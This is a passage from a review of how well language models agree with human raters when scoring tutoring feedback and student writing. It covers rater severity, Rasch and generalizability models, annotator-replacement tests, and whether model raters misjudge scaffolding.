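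The right response to a low ceiling on agreement depends on its cause, which cannot be identified from the coefficient alone. If the rubric is vague, the researchers can rewrite it and recalibrate the teachers. But suppose half the teachers believe that a struggling child should see a worked step and half believe that this spoils the exercise. Each group could be perfectly consistent, and better calibration would only teach one group to score against its convictions. A model that matched the average would match neither group. The panel would then need two reference scores, or a decision about which view of teaching the school holds.

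### Severity, central tendency and halo

Agreement figures combine different kinds of error, some of which are easy to correct. Testing specialists call the consistent errors rater effects. They include severity, leniency and two other faults on Zhang's list. One is central tendency, where a rater avoids the ends of the scale, and the other is the halo effect, where one strong feature influences the scores for the rest. On a feedback panel, for example, a rater might give a hint a higher score for guidance than its content deserves because its tone is warm.

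The usual tool for separating severity from quality is the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that treats each score as the result of several influences, or facets. In the version that Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, applied to student writing,

$$\ln\frac{P(x=k)}{P(x=k-1)} = \theta_j - \tau_i - \delta_n - \beta_k$$

The left side is the log of the odds that a rater gives a score of $k$ rather than the score just below it. For a feedback panel, $\theta_j$ would be the quality of response $j$, $\tau_i$ the severity of rater $i$, $\delta_n$ the difficulty of doing well on criterion $n$, and $\beta_k$ the difficulty of the step up to score $k$. All four are measured in logits. If a model is one logit more severe than a teacher, its odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are lower by a factor of about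 2.7. For a hint that the teacher is equally likely to score 1 or 2, the model would give it a 2 27% of the time.

The Rasch model requires that raters score some of the same responses. If a teacher's scores for fifty hints average 1.6 and a language model's scores for fifty others average 1.2, the language model may be harsher or may have scored worse hints, and there is no way to calculate which. If both also score the same twenty hints, and the language model averages 0.4 lower on those too, the difference is probably due to severity. The Rasch model makes this comparison for all raters at once and estimates the score each response would have received from a rater of average severity.

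Jiao and colleagues used it to compare ten language models with two certified raters for the AP Chinese exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. The models and raters scored 120 short texts by 30 college students of Mandarin, who each wrote two stories and two email replies. The texts are student work rather than feedback, and most of the models are now old, but few studies of feedback have examined rater effects in such detail.

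The raters differed greatly in severity on the overall scores. Gemini 2.0 was the harshest at 1.25 logits, and the more lenient human was at −0.81. This gap of about two logits means the human's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores were almost eight times Gemini's. The two humans also differed by 0.6 logits, twice the 0.3 at which Jiao and colleagues considered a difference large enough to matter.

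GPT-4 was harsher than the human raters, although Jiao and colleagues call it the most neutral rater because its severity was close to zero. Zero here is the average severity of the whole panel, and ten of the twelve raters were language models. On the separate scores for task completion, delivery and language use, taken together, all ten models were more severe than both humans. A school that runs this analysis on a mixed panel should set zero at the teachers' average if it wants to know how a model differs from its teachers.

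The evidence on central tendency is harder to interpret. The humans' overall scores varied less than the Rasch model predicted, which Jiao and colleagues take as a sign of possible central tendency, but this can also happen when a rater follows the consensus closely. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) reports standard deviations for one of the email tasks that favour the second explanation. They were 1.11 and 1.17 for the humans and 0.67 for Gemini 1.5, so the humans kept to the middle less than Gemini did on that task.

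Jiao and colleagues measured how consistent each rater was across twelve separate scores per student. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of the human raters tied for the highest consistency, at 0.94. A high figure can also result from a halo effect, in which a first impression decides all twelve scores.

No model consistently agreed best with the humans. GPT-4o's kappas with the two humans were 0.87 and 0.90 on the easier email task, where the humans' kappa with each other was 0.87, but 0.53 and 0.39 on one of the stories. For each of the four tasks, at least one model's overall scores agreed with one of the humans better than the humans agreed with each other, but with ten models and only 30 texts per task, one model is likely to do well partly by luck. On task completion, where the humans had clearer standards and agreed better, none of the ten models agreed with either human better than the humans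 agreed with each other on any task.

In 32 of the 40 comparisons of overall scores, the models agreed more closely with one of the two human raters than with the other. That rater had supplied the examples from which the models learned to score, and the models may have picked up the rater's personal habits from them. Severity may also have contributed, since this rater was the stricter of the two and most of the models were stricter still. A feedback panel should therefore test a model against teachers who had no part in preparing it.

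### What newer models do with student work

The best evidence on recent models also comes from student essays, so its figures can't be taken as estimates for feedback, but it is useful here for the kinds of error it reveals. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the report of a project led from the University of Cambridge, compares official marks with those of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays. The essays came from 125 students at three British universities and were written for 87 assignments. The researchers tried 27 prompts on each model, with and without the full rubric and information about the usual spread of marks. They used a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model, and combined the three models' marks in a weighted average.

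| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average gap (marks out of 100) | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The same models with the same prompts did almost twice as well at Cambridge as at Manchester Metropolitan, and OpRaise advises universities not to rely on results from other institutions. It describes the Cambridge figure as close to what two human markers would achieve, but this comparison is loose because each essay had one official mark and no independent second one.

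The models disagreed with the human markers even though their own marks were largely consistent. When they marked 100 essays again over five days, Gemini and Claude gave identical marks 98% to 99% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 84% of the time. The models also agreed with one another much better than with the humans, with kappas above 0.74 for every pair of models. All three tended to give higher marks for longer essays, more complex sentences or a wider vocabulary, although these features had almost no relation to the human marks.

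The models' marks also bunched in the middle. Every model gave several marks fewer than humans did to essays that humans had marked at 75, and several more to essays marked at 50. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Alexandru Marcoci, one of the researchers, attributes this to humans being more willing to single out exceptional or weak work.

Part of the pattern would appear with any second marker, human or machine. An essay that received 75 probably had some luck with its marker, so a second mark will be lower on average. Noise also widens the spread of human marks. If two human markers correlated at 0.5, a marker who reported their shared judgement without any noise would produce only $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 71%, of the human spread. OpRaise's models produced between 47% and 82% of the human spread. By this standard, 82% is not a fault, but 47% is more compression than removing noise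 would explain. On a feedback panel with a scale from 0 to 2, a rater with that much compression would give many 1s, including to hints that reveal the whole answer and deserve a 0.

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays on seven criteria, with four different prompts. ChatGPT marked weak essays up and strong ones down, as OpRaise's models did. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) also reports that ChatGPT's average marks were higher than the human ones in all but one case, and that on one essay the gap was 40 marks out of 100.

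A model that marks too cautiously can look lenient in one class and harsh in another. Suppose it starts from 60 and moves only half as far from it as a human would. If the human average is 54, the model's average will be 57, but if the human average is 66, the model's will be 63. Kay and colleagues' essays may have averaged below ChatGPT's starting point, or ChatGPT may have been lenient as well as cautious. Either way, it is not safe to assume that an AI rater on a panel will mark high, especially as the ten models in the AP Chinese study were mostly harsher than people.

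Kay and colleagues also found that overall marks were fairly close on average, while marks for individual criteria differed considerably. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total, so a feedback panel that checks a model only on total scores could miss that it is too generous about guidance and too strict about tone.

More explicit criteria may improve agreement. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, compared GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and other recent models with human markers on structured questions, essays and scientific plots. They argue that a model's marks are more trustworthy when they can be tied to definite criteria. The results for feedback fit this argument, since Srinivasa and colleagues' model rater did well with a separate checklist for every response, and o1 came closest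 to the humans on concealment, where it could compare a hint with the sample answers in its prompt.

In *I Code or AI Code*, Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 transcripts of 87 recordings from Hong Kong kindergartens and compared its scores with human raters' scores on a standard observation scale. Agreement was closer on the quality of teachers' feedback than on how they organised the classroom or supported instruction generally. GPT-5's scores reflected some of the differences between classrooms but did not consistently match the human scores, so Fong and colleagues recommend it for preliminary screening only. The recordings were also easier to follow than most, because screening for clear speech had removed 83% of the available videos.

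### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) compare the model with each human rater in turn instead of setting a fixed pass mark. Their test is of the kind that Thomas and colleagues describe, and it requires every human rater to score the same responses.

Take three teachers who give a hint 2, 2 and 0, and a model that gives it 2. Leave out the teacher who gave 0. The model matches both of the others and the left-out teacher matches neither, so the model does better on this hint. Now leave out one of the teachers who gave 2. The remaining scores are 2 and 0, and the model and the left-out teacher each match one of them, which is a tie. Over all the hints, let $\rho^f$ be the share on which the model did at least as well as the left-out teacher, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the teacher did at least as well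 as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats that teacher if the data show, with statistical significance, that

$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The researcher repeats this for every teacher, correcting for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half the teachers.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ compensates for the higher cost of human scores, and it can decide the outcome. Suppose that on 100 hints the model does at least as well as a teacher on 80, and the teacher does at least as well as the model on 88. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the model does not beat the teacher, because her lead of 8 points is too close to the permitted 10 to rule out chance. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the model beats her, even though her scores are closer to her colleagues' than the model's are. A pass therefore means that the model is good enough given its lower cost, and a school may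 choose a different $\varepsilon$ from a research group.

Chen and colleagues did not run this test, but their figures suggest that o1 could pass only with a generous allowance. A left-out human gave the same score as another human 79% of the time, while o1 did so 69% of the time. Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of them. This is encouraging for a researcher who can test many combinations, but it is little evidence of whether any particular one would pass.

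Schools would often be unable to run the test because it requires the same people to score every response. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of responses, takes a few human scores for each, and replaces one of them with the model's score. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human scores with alpha for the mixed ones. By default, the model passes if the data show that the replacement raises disagreement by less than a tenth. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of model-dataset pairs, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task.

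The permitted loss grows as human agreement falls. With a human alpha of 0.6, disagreement is 0.4 and alpha may drop by up to 0.04. With a human alpha of 0.2, the permitted loss is 0.08, or two-fifths of the original agreement. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because there is too little shared judgement to preserve. A feedback panel only just above 0.2 should probably set a stricter limit than the default.

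Passing shows that a model resembles the people on the panel. If they were researchers, the result doesn't show whether the model resembles teachers, and if they all missed the same subtle leak in a hint, the model scores better by missing it too. A model can even pass the original test while ignoring the hints. Suppose three teachers each fail 3 hints out of 100, never the same ones, and a model passes every hint. Whenever a teacher fails a hint, the model agrees with the other two, so it does at least as well as the left-out teacher on all 100 hints, while the teacher does at least as well as the model on 97. The model easily beats all three teachers without detecting any bad hints. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified procedure for such lopsided scores, and Omar and colleagues' minimum alpha would rule this case out.

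A model and a human rater can also give the same score for different reasons. For one AP Chinese email task, Hua and colleagues measured how similar the models' written explanations were to a human rater's. For several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the explanations were on average slightly less similar when the scores matched exactly than when they differed by one point. The measure is crude because it compares wording and general meaning, but the results give no evidence that matching scores reflect matching reasoning.

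Omar and colleagues also point out that their test compares a model with a typical member of the whole pool, so a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group. If four language-support teachers in a pool of twenty mark hints down for vocabulary their students could not understand, a model whose scores don't account for vocabulary might still pass. To find out whether it can stand in for those four, the school would have to test it against their scores alone.

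## Why models and teachers differ on scaffolding

A rater can check most items on a feedback rubric against the text. The wording shows whether a hint is friendly, and anyone who knows the answer can see whether the hint contains it. Scaffolding is harder to score because the right amount of help depends on what the student can do next. "Find a common denominator" may be just enough for a child who has added fractions before but can't remember how to start. It is too little help for a child who has never heard the term, and too much for one who was about to think of that step.

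A rater often doesn't know which child will read the feedback. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of what matters lies outside the conversation, such as the student's goal, what is at stake in the task and how long the student has already spent on it. A guiding question can suit a student who is making slow progress but frustrate one who has been stuck for hours. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) studied conversations between a chatbot and students on an AI course, and found that the outcomes after each kind of help varied with the situation. For example, when students made mentally demanding requests for code, stepwise guidance was followed by a larger drop in confusion, while demanding debugging problems more often stayed unresolved after direct answers. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra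 and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of AI tutors and found many evaluations of teaching quality but far less evidence on help adapted to the individual learner.

### Four hints for one answer

Chen and colleagues' rubric shows how giving good help can conflict with holding back the answer. In one of their examples, a short function prints two numbers with the smaller one first. The student described each branch, saying roughly that it prints x and then y if x is smaller, and otherwise y and then x. Students in the course were meant to state the code's purpose, such as "prints two given numbers in numerical order". The table summarises four feedback messages on this answer, with the human raters' scores.

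| Message | Acknowledging | Identifying | Guiding | Concealing | Conversational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Praise for knowing which number comes first, and advice to sum up the overall effect without the if/else | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B. A request for a higher-level explanation, with questions about what x and y are and what order they print in | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| C. A question about what printing x first means, followed by the statement that the smaller number always comes first | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
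| D. "Super close!", and a question about whether the function really asks for user input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Messages C and D have the same total. C gives the answer away, so it loses points for concealment but not for guidance, while D conceals the answer but gives no useful guidance. Chen and colleagues suggest that guidance should probably carry the most weight, with concealment perhaps second on a first attempt. The choice of weights can change which message ranks higher. If guidance counts double, C scores 7 and D scores 5, and these scores are reversed if concealment counts double instead.

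Message B lost a concealment point even though it only asks questions. Asking what order the numbers print in reveals the idea of order to the student, which is most of what the description lacked. A rater therefore can't judge scaffolding by checking whether a message asks questions.

When an answer is short, a tutor sometimes cannot point out an error without correcting it. Another student wrote that a piece of code computes "the average of the function", when it computes the average of a list. The reply explained that the average was of the function's parameter, not of the function itself. It earned 2 for identifying the issue and 2 for guidance, but 0 for concealment because it gave away the correction the student needed.

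To score concealment, a rater also has to guess what the student knows, because the criterion penalises revealing the answer "beyond what the student already understands". The student who received message C may have understood that the smaller number comes first but not said so, in which case C supplied a better phrase rather than a new idea. Chen and colleagues limited the rubric to first attempts and acknowledge that concealment matters less in later ones, when withholding the answer may even do harm. One teaching assistant, whose feedback averaged 83 words, did poorly on concealment, but Chen and colleagues judged that the feedback would have suited students who had already tried several times. Raters are therefore more likely to disagree if they aren't told which attempt the feedback responds to.

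The model rater, o1, agreed with the humans less on guidance than on concealment, perhaps because a rater scoring guidance has to predict what a student will do after reading the hint.

### Direct comparisons

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI tutors teach differently when their instructions mention a student's gender, family income, first language or immigration background. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored the tutors. The study first checked the model's labels against those of three researchers in AI for education, using 180 tutor turns from 18 conversations with a simulated student about maths, physics or chemistry. The three researchers refined the rubric over four workshops and then labelled each turn independently. A turn counted as scaffolded if the tutor set a specific question or task that moved the student forward and did not answer it in the same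 turn.

| Dimension | Krippendorff's alpha, three humans | Krippendorff's alpha, model and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the mistake | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Answer leakage | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Scaffolding | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Actionability | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Tone of corrections | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In their discussion, Zhao and colleagues report agreement between the model and people of 0.94 to 1.00 on the dimensions other than scaffolding and actionability, but their table has 0.87 for leakage. Either way, the model agreed with people least on scaffolding and actionability. People also agreed with one another least on those two, so the low figures do not show that the model had a special problem with scaffolding.

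A rough calculation can separate the two effects. The model's labels were compared with the consensus of three people, which is less noisy than one person's labels. If every pair of people correlates at $r$, and their errors are independent, one more equally reliable person would correlate with the average of the three at

$$\frac{\sqrt{3}\,r}{\sqrt{1+2r}}$$

If alpha is treated as a correlation, which is only approximately right, a fourth researcher might have reached 0.87 for scaffolding and 0.95 for leakage. The model was a somewhat worse rater, falling short by about the same amount on both dimensions, 0.08.

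The model's errors on scaffolding still followed a recognisable pattern. In one conversation, a student was trying to name the state in which water is neither quite liquid nor quite gas. The tutor supplied the term, "supercritical fluid", asked whether the student could recall the reason for the name, and then added that it had to do with passing a critical point on the phase diagram. The human raters decided that this was not scaffolding and that it left the student nothing substantial to do. The model credited the tutor on both counts, although its instructions specifically ruled out questions that the tutor answers in the same turn. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model gave credit for the question regardless of whether the tutor had also answered it. However, they illustrate this leniency with a single conversation rather than a count of how many disagreements went each way.

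Some of the difference may come from the instructions. The model's prompt included an instruction to mark leakage when in doubt, but no similar instruction for scaffolding. The definitions of leakage also differed. Human raters could accept a hint that only narrowed the search, while the model had to count as leakage any hint so specific that it left only one possible next thought. When human and model raters get differently worded instructions, researchers can't tell how much of the disagreement is about teaching.

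A second study, *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, also found that a model rated responses as leaving more work for the student than people did. Two of its authors and GPT-4o-mini placed 300 chatbot responses on a five-level scale of how much help each gave. The two humans gave 95% of the responses the same level, with a kappa of 0.90. GPT-4o-mini matched their agreed labels on only 75% of the 150 responses set aside for testing. Most of its errors involved the top two levels, where the tutor either explains an approach that the student must still apply or supplies a finished solution. Across all 300 responses, it labelled 57 finished solutions as explanations and made the opposite mistake 9 times. Newer models may not share this fault, since GPT-4o-mini is small and old and had also written the responses. The study used it to label 14,637 responses and classed 55% as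 finished solutions, which is probably too low.

#### When people are more lenient

In Gai, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *ExplainRoute*, the human raters were the lenient ones. The system they tested is a programming tutor that reads a line of Java code and a student's explanation of it. It is meant to reply with a question, not an answer. They compared five versions:

- one that gives the answer;
- one that always asks the student to explain the code in their own words;
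- one that always asks a targeted question about what the student seems to have missed;
- one that chooses between those two kinds of question;
- one that asks an open question without having seen the student's explanation.

Three teaching assistants from an introductory Java course scored 200 responses from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including actionability and safety from leakage. MiniMax-M2.7, a language model, scored these and other responses on the same rubric. The teaching assistants' average scores and the model's had a rank correlation of 0.57, and both put the versions in much the same order. The three versions that asked questions after reading the student's explanation were close together at the top, followed by the one that gave a direct answer and then the one that asked a question without reading the explanation.

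The model scored the blind question much lower than the teaching assistants did, with an average of 2.82 compared with their 3.92. The teaching assistants' overall average was 0.27 points higher than the model's, and this one version accounts for about 0.22 of those points.

The model scored the direct answer about 1.4 points above the blind question, while the teaching assistants scored it only about 0.3 above. The model may give explicit explanation too much credit, or the teaching assistants may have scored too generously a question that took no account of what the student had written. Gai and colleagues also point out that the model and the teaching assistants could both see which version had produced each response. A label identifying the tutor as uninformed could alone have lowered the model's scores.

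These results also suggest that an overall quality score only weakly separates telling from guiding. The model rated direct answers 4.20 out of 5 on average, against 4.52 to 4.66 for the three informed kinds of question. It even gave direct answers 4.83 for safety from leakage, perhaps because it took into account that this version was supposed to answer. The difference was clear on actionability, where direct answers scored 2.83 and the questions about 4.5. A school that wants a tutor to hold back answers would learn more from the actionability score than from the average or the leakage score.

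#### Easier cases

Models do better when tutors differ sharply. In *Automating Pedagogical Evaluation of LLM-based Conversational Agents*, Pauzi, Dodman and Mavrikis had GPT-4o write six dialogue excerpts about building a concept map, three with a Socratic tutor, who teaches by asking questions, and three without. Twelve people and LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a Google model trained for education, answered yes-or-no questions about each excerpt. On whether the tutor helped without directly giving the answer, the median kappa between the model and a person was 0.62. Agreement was higher on whether the next step was clear (a mean of 0.83) and on encouraging tone (0.97), but the median was only about 0.20 on whether the tutor identified mistakes.

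These figures are fragile. If a person answers yes for three dialogues and no for three, and the model disagrees about one, kappa drops from 1 to 0.67. Also, only two of the twelve people worked in education, and five were unfamiliar with the Socratic method. But a larger test supports the same general point. When Neagu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's ratings with human labels for 550 conversations, the model distinguished high from low scaffolding with 93.8% accuracy. Telling a lecture from a guiding question is much easier than deciding whether a question leaves enough for a student to do.

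None of these comparisons used a panel of practising schoolteachers. Gai and colleagues' teaching assistants came closest, and they were also the only group clearly more lenient than the model. With one study of each kind of rater, that may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to assume that results from researchers will hold for teachers.

### What teachers choose

In at least one blind comparison, educators recruited by Pal Chowdhury and colleagues preferred a tutor running on a language model to human tutors on all four qualities they judged, including scaffolding. This is evidence against the idea that models judge scaffolding by a standard teachers reject, because teachers should then dislike the help that models write. Chen and colleagues' human raters also thought well of the feedback that o1 wrote, giving it an average of 8.50 out of 10, higher than seven of the nine teaching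 assistants.

But o1 had instructions not to reveal the answer, and models given few instructions behave differently. More than 95% of GPT-4o-mini's responses on the AI course explained an approach or solved the task outright. For *TutorMoments*, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, experienced maths teachers picked moments from real tutoring sessions and judged whether the student needed support or was ready for a harder push. Models with minimal instructions often gave more support than students needed and rarely pushed them. Instructions that described what the evaluation was looking for improved the models' choices substantially.

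Writing feedback and rating it are also different tasks. A model that withholds the answer when told to may still fail to notice when another tutor gives it away. The educators' preference therefore shows that a model can produce scaffolding that teachers like, but it provides little evidence of whether a model can recognise scaffolding.

Teachers' edits show that they don't always want scaffolding in daily use. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 feedback drafts that GPT-4 or DeepSeek-V3 wrote in response to students' short answers, mostly in chemistry and computing. The 117 teachers could send each draft as it was, edit it or replace it, and they sent 77.8% unchanged. The drafts they edited averaged 48 words, against 42 for the others, and the teachers cut them to an average of 41.

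Teachers' edits changed the kind of feedback as well as its length. They often moved a draft from what Borchers and colleagues call high-information feedback, which includes explanations, strategies or prompts to reflect, towards corrective feedback, which marks an answer right or wrong or gives the right one with little explanation. For example, a chemistry teacher might cut a paragraph of explanation and questions down to "The table is ordered by atomic number, not mass." This is clear and quick to read, but it would probably score 0 for concealment under Chen and colleagues' rubric.

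Teachers' edits reflect the time they had as well as their beliefs about teaching, so the edits alone don't show that teachers think scaffolding is overrated. If students had no chance to resubmit, withholding the answer would have served little purpose. Teachers also differed in how much they edited. Of the 117 teachers, 57 changed nothing, while the most active tenth changed about two-thirds of their drafts or more. An unchanged draft is only weak evidence of approval, since a busy teacher may send feedback that a careful rater would mark down. The edits do show that feedback some teachers prefer to send can score low on a rubric that rewards questions and explanation.

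### What could explain the differences

Clearer rubrics do seem to help people agree, but precise wording is evidently not enough for every model. On the five-level scale, two humans agreed almost perfectly, yet the model differed from them on a quarter of the test responses. gpt-oss-120b also gave credit for a question that the tutor answered, despite an explicit rule against such questions. However, the people had more than the wording to help them. Zhao and colleagues' annotators had discussed the rubric in four workshops, and the two authors who used the five-level scale were part of the team that created it. A fairer test would give a newcomer only the written instructions and see whether they made the same mistakes as the model.

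Not knowing the student explains why scaffolding scores vary so much, but it doesn't easily explain why models and people differ, since both lack the same information if they see only the text. They might still differ if experienced teachers imagine students they have taught. Chen and colleagues' panel allows a small check, because Raters 1 and 3 had taught students on the course and Rater 2 had not. If that experience mattered a great deal, Raters 1 and 3 should have agreed best with each other. Instead, they agreed least of the three pairs on concealment (a kappa of 0.67, compared with 0.72 and 0.75) and came between the other pairs on guidance (0.57, compared with 0.52 and 0.60). o1's scores were also not consistently closer to Rater 2's than to the others'. These figures give no sign that knowing the students set people apart from the model, although the three raters had discussed sixty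 responses beforehand, so Rater 2 may have learned from the others.

Teachers also disagree among themselves for good reasons. Ai2 had several teachers judge each moment in its benchmark and took the majority view when they disagreed. If two teachers want to challenge a student and one wants to help, the benchmark counts a tutor that helps as wrong, even though an experienced teacher would have done the same. Some apparent model errors on scaffolding probably come from this kind of disagreement. But it can't explain the 57 finished solutions that GPT-4o-mini labelled as explanations, because the two humans who labelled them hardly disagreed.

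The remaining explanation is that models may judge help by its appearance. A question looks like scaffolding even when the next sentence answers it, and a complete solution with commentary looks like an explanation. This accounts for the one-sided errors better than the other explanations do. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that models reward answers, since MiniMax-M2.7 scored all three kinds of informed question above the direct answer. Models seem to have difficulty working out what is left for the student to do after everything the tutor has said.

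The evidence for this is still thin, mainly one published conversation and the errors of one small model. A stronger model may be good at judging what the tutor has left for the student to work out. A panel could easily test this by having its model rater write down what remains for the student before it gives a score. If the model lists nothing for the supercritical fluid turn and then withholds the credit, it originally overlooked how much the tutor gave away, and a better prompt can reduce that error. If it lists "recall the reason for the name", it has misunderstood what the tutor gave away.

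### Whether leniency cancels out

Zhao and colleagues argue that their model rater's leniency does not affect their main results. They compare how a tutor treats two groups of students, such as native and non-native speakers of English, working on the same questions. They reason that if the model is too generous to the tutor in both cases, both scores rise and the difference between them stays the same.

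That is correct if the model adds the same amount to both scores. But the error they describe has a specific trigger, and the trigger may be more common with one group. Let $p$ be the share of turns that people would call scaffolded, and $q$ the share in which the tutor asks a question and then answers it. If the model wrongly gives credit for a fraction $c$ of those self-answered questions, it will report a scaffolding rate of $p + cq$. The difference it reports between groups A and B is then

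$$(p_A - p_B) + c\,(q_A - q_B)$$

The second term disappears only if the tutor answers its own questions equally often with both groups. Suppose it scaffolds 60% of turns with native speakers and answers its own question in 10%, but with non-native speakers it scaffolds 50% and answers its own question in 20%. A model that counts every self-answered question as scaffolding will put the scaffolding rate at 70% for both groups. This leniency hides that the tutor does more of the thinking for non-native speakers, which is the kind of unfairness the benchmark is meant to detect.

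Even leniency that treats both groups alike can shrink a difference. If the model wrongly passes a fraction $f$ of all unscaffolded turns, whichever group they come from, it reports $p + f(1-p)$, and the difference becomes

$$(1-f)(p_A - p_B)$$

If a rater overlooks a fraction $f = 0.2$ of the failures in each group, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 8, because the group with more failures has more of them overlooked. This kind of error shrinks the gap but does not change its direction.

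In Gai and colleagues' results, leniency largely cancelled out in two comparisons but not in a third. The first two compared the version that chose its type of question with the two that always used the same type. The differences were 0.05 and 0.01 points in the teaching assistants' scores, and −0.08 and −0.14 in the model's. All are small, so any leniency had largely cancelled out. The third compared the same version with the blind question, and the gap was 0.74 in the teaching assistants' scores and 1.70 in the model's. Leniency did not cancel out here because the teaching assistants were generous mainly to the blind question. Both sets of scores favoured the same version, but they would have given very different estimates of the improvement to anyone deciding whether it justified a more complicated tutor.

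A rater's leniency is therefore more likely to cancel out when the responses being compared are similar in form, such as two kinds of short question. A teacher's brief correction and a model's paragraph of praise, explanation and questions differ more, so one of them will probably contain more of what the rater scores too generously and gain more from the leniency.

To find out, researchers need to have people score a sample from each side of the comparison and measure the model's error separately for each. Zhao and colleagues' check was too small for this, with 18 conversations covering nine descriptions of students, or about two for each. For a comparison between two groups, a hundred or so human-scored turns from each would at least reveal a large difference in leniency, provided the turns came from many different conversations.

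## Whether adding a model makes panel scores more reliable

A panel averages several raters' scores because one rater's errors tend to offset another's. A language model can score every response again at little cost. Whether adding its scores makes the average more reliable depends on how large its errors are and how far they repeat errors already in the average. Generalizability theory, which testing specialists have used since the 1970s, provides a way to work this out.

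### Where the variance comes from

Suppose ten tutors each write hints for the same five student mistakes, and three raters score all the hints. Some tutors are better than others, which is what the researchers want to measure. Some mistakes are harder to respond to and some raters are more severe, but these differences affect every tutor alike and leave the ranking unchanged. Other differences disturb the ranking, such as a tutor being good on fractions and poor on decimals, or a rater particularly liking one tutor's style. The remaining variation, including a rater's lapses on single hints, goes into a residual.

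The theory estimates a variance for each of these sources. Let $p$ stand for the people whom the panel compares (tutors here, students in an exam), $t$ for tasks and $r$ for raters. If the panel averages over $n_t$ tasks and $n_r$ raters, the generalizability coefficient is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{pt}^2}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma_{pr}^2}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma_{ptr}^2}{n_t n_r}}$$

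The first term, $\sigma_p^2$, is the true variance between people, and the other three are error. Adding raters shrinks only the terms divided by $n_r$. When a decision uses a pass mark, rater severity also counts as error, so the coefficient is lower.

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied this method to the 120 AP Chinese stories and emails from Jiao and colleagues' study of severity. Two certified human raters and seven language models, the newest being o1 and Gemini 2.0, scored every text. The texts were student work rather than feedback, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

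| Source of variance in overall scores | Humans, stories | Humans, emails | Models, stories | Models, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.286 | 0.504 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Student × task | 0.093 | 0.297 | 0.130 | 0.433 |
| Student × rater | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.094 | 0.021 |
| Residual | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.311 | 0.396 |

With two stories, two emails and two raters, Song and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for models. The human figure is easy to rebuild. A student's final score is half the story average plus half the email average, so each variance counts for a quarter. True variance also includes the covariance between the two kinds of writing, 0.302:

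$$\tfrac14(0.286 + 0.504 + 2 \times 0.302) = 0.349$$

The error has three parts. Student × task contributes $\tfrac14(0.093 + 0.297)/2 = 0.049$. Student × rater, with a covariance of 0.028, contributes $\tfrac14(0.059 + 0.054 + 2 \times 0.028)/2 = 0.021$. The residual contributes $\tfrac14(0.068 + 0.088)/4 = 0.010$. They sum to 0.080, so the reliability is $0.349/(0.349 + 0.080) = 0.81$.

The same steps give 0.68 for the models instead of 0.71. The models' separate coefficients for stories and emails match the table, so the most likely explanation is a misprint in one of the two covariances, which affect only the combined figure. Two models were less reliable than two people by either figure.

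Much of the gap comes from the residuals, which are more than four times as large for the models as for the humans. The models disagreed about individual texts in ways unrelated to a general preference for one student. For a panel that scores particular hints and doesn't generalize to other tasks, the relevant coefficient treats the task as fixed. On this measure, a single human rater scores 0.75 on stories and 0.85 on emails, and a single model scores 0.54 and 0.65. By the usual formula for averaging raters, about three of these models would match one person.

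Adding tasks may improve reliability more than adding raters of any kind. For emails, the largest source of error in the human scores was student × task, meaning that students did well on one email and badly on the other. With two emails, unlimited human raters would raise the reliability coefficient only from 0.72 to 0.77, while keeping two raters and doubling the emails to four would raise it to 0.82. Researchers who compare tutors should therefore consider collecting hints on more mistakes before they add a rater.

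### Weighting by headcount

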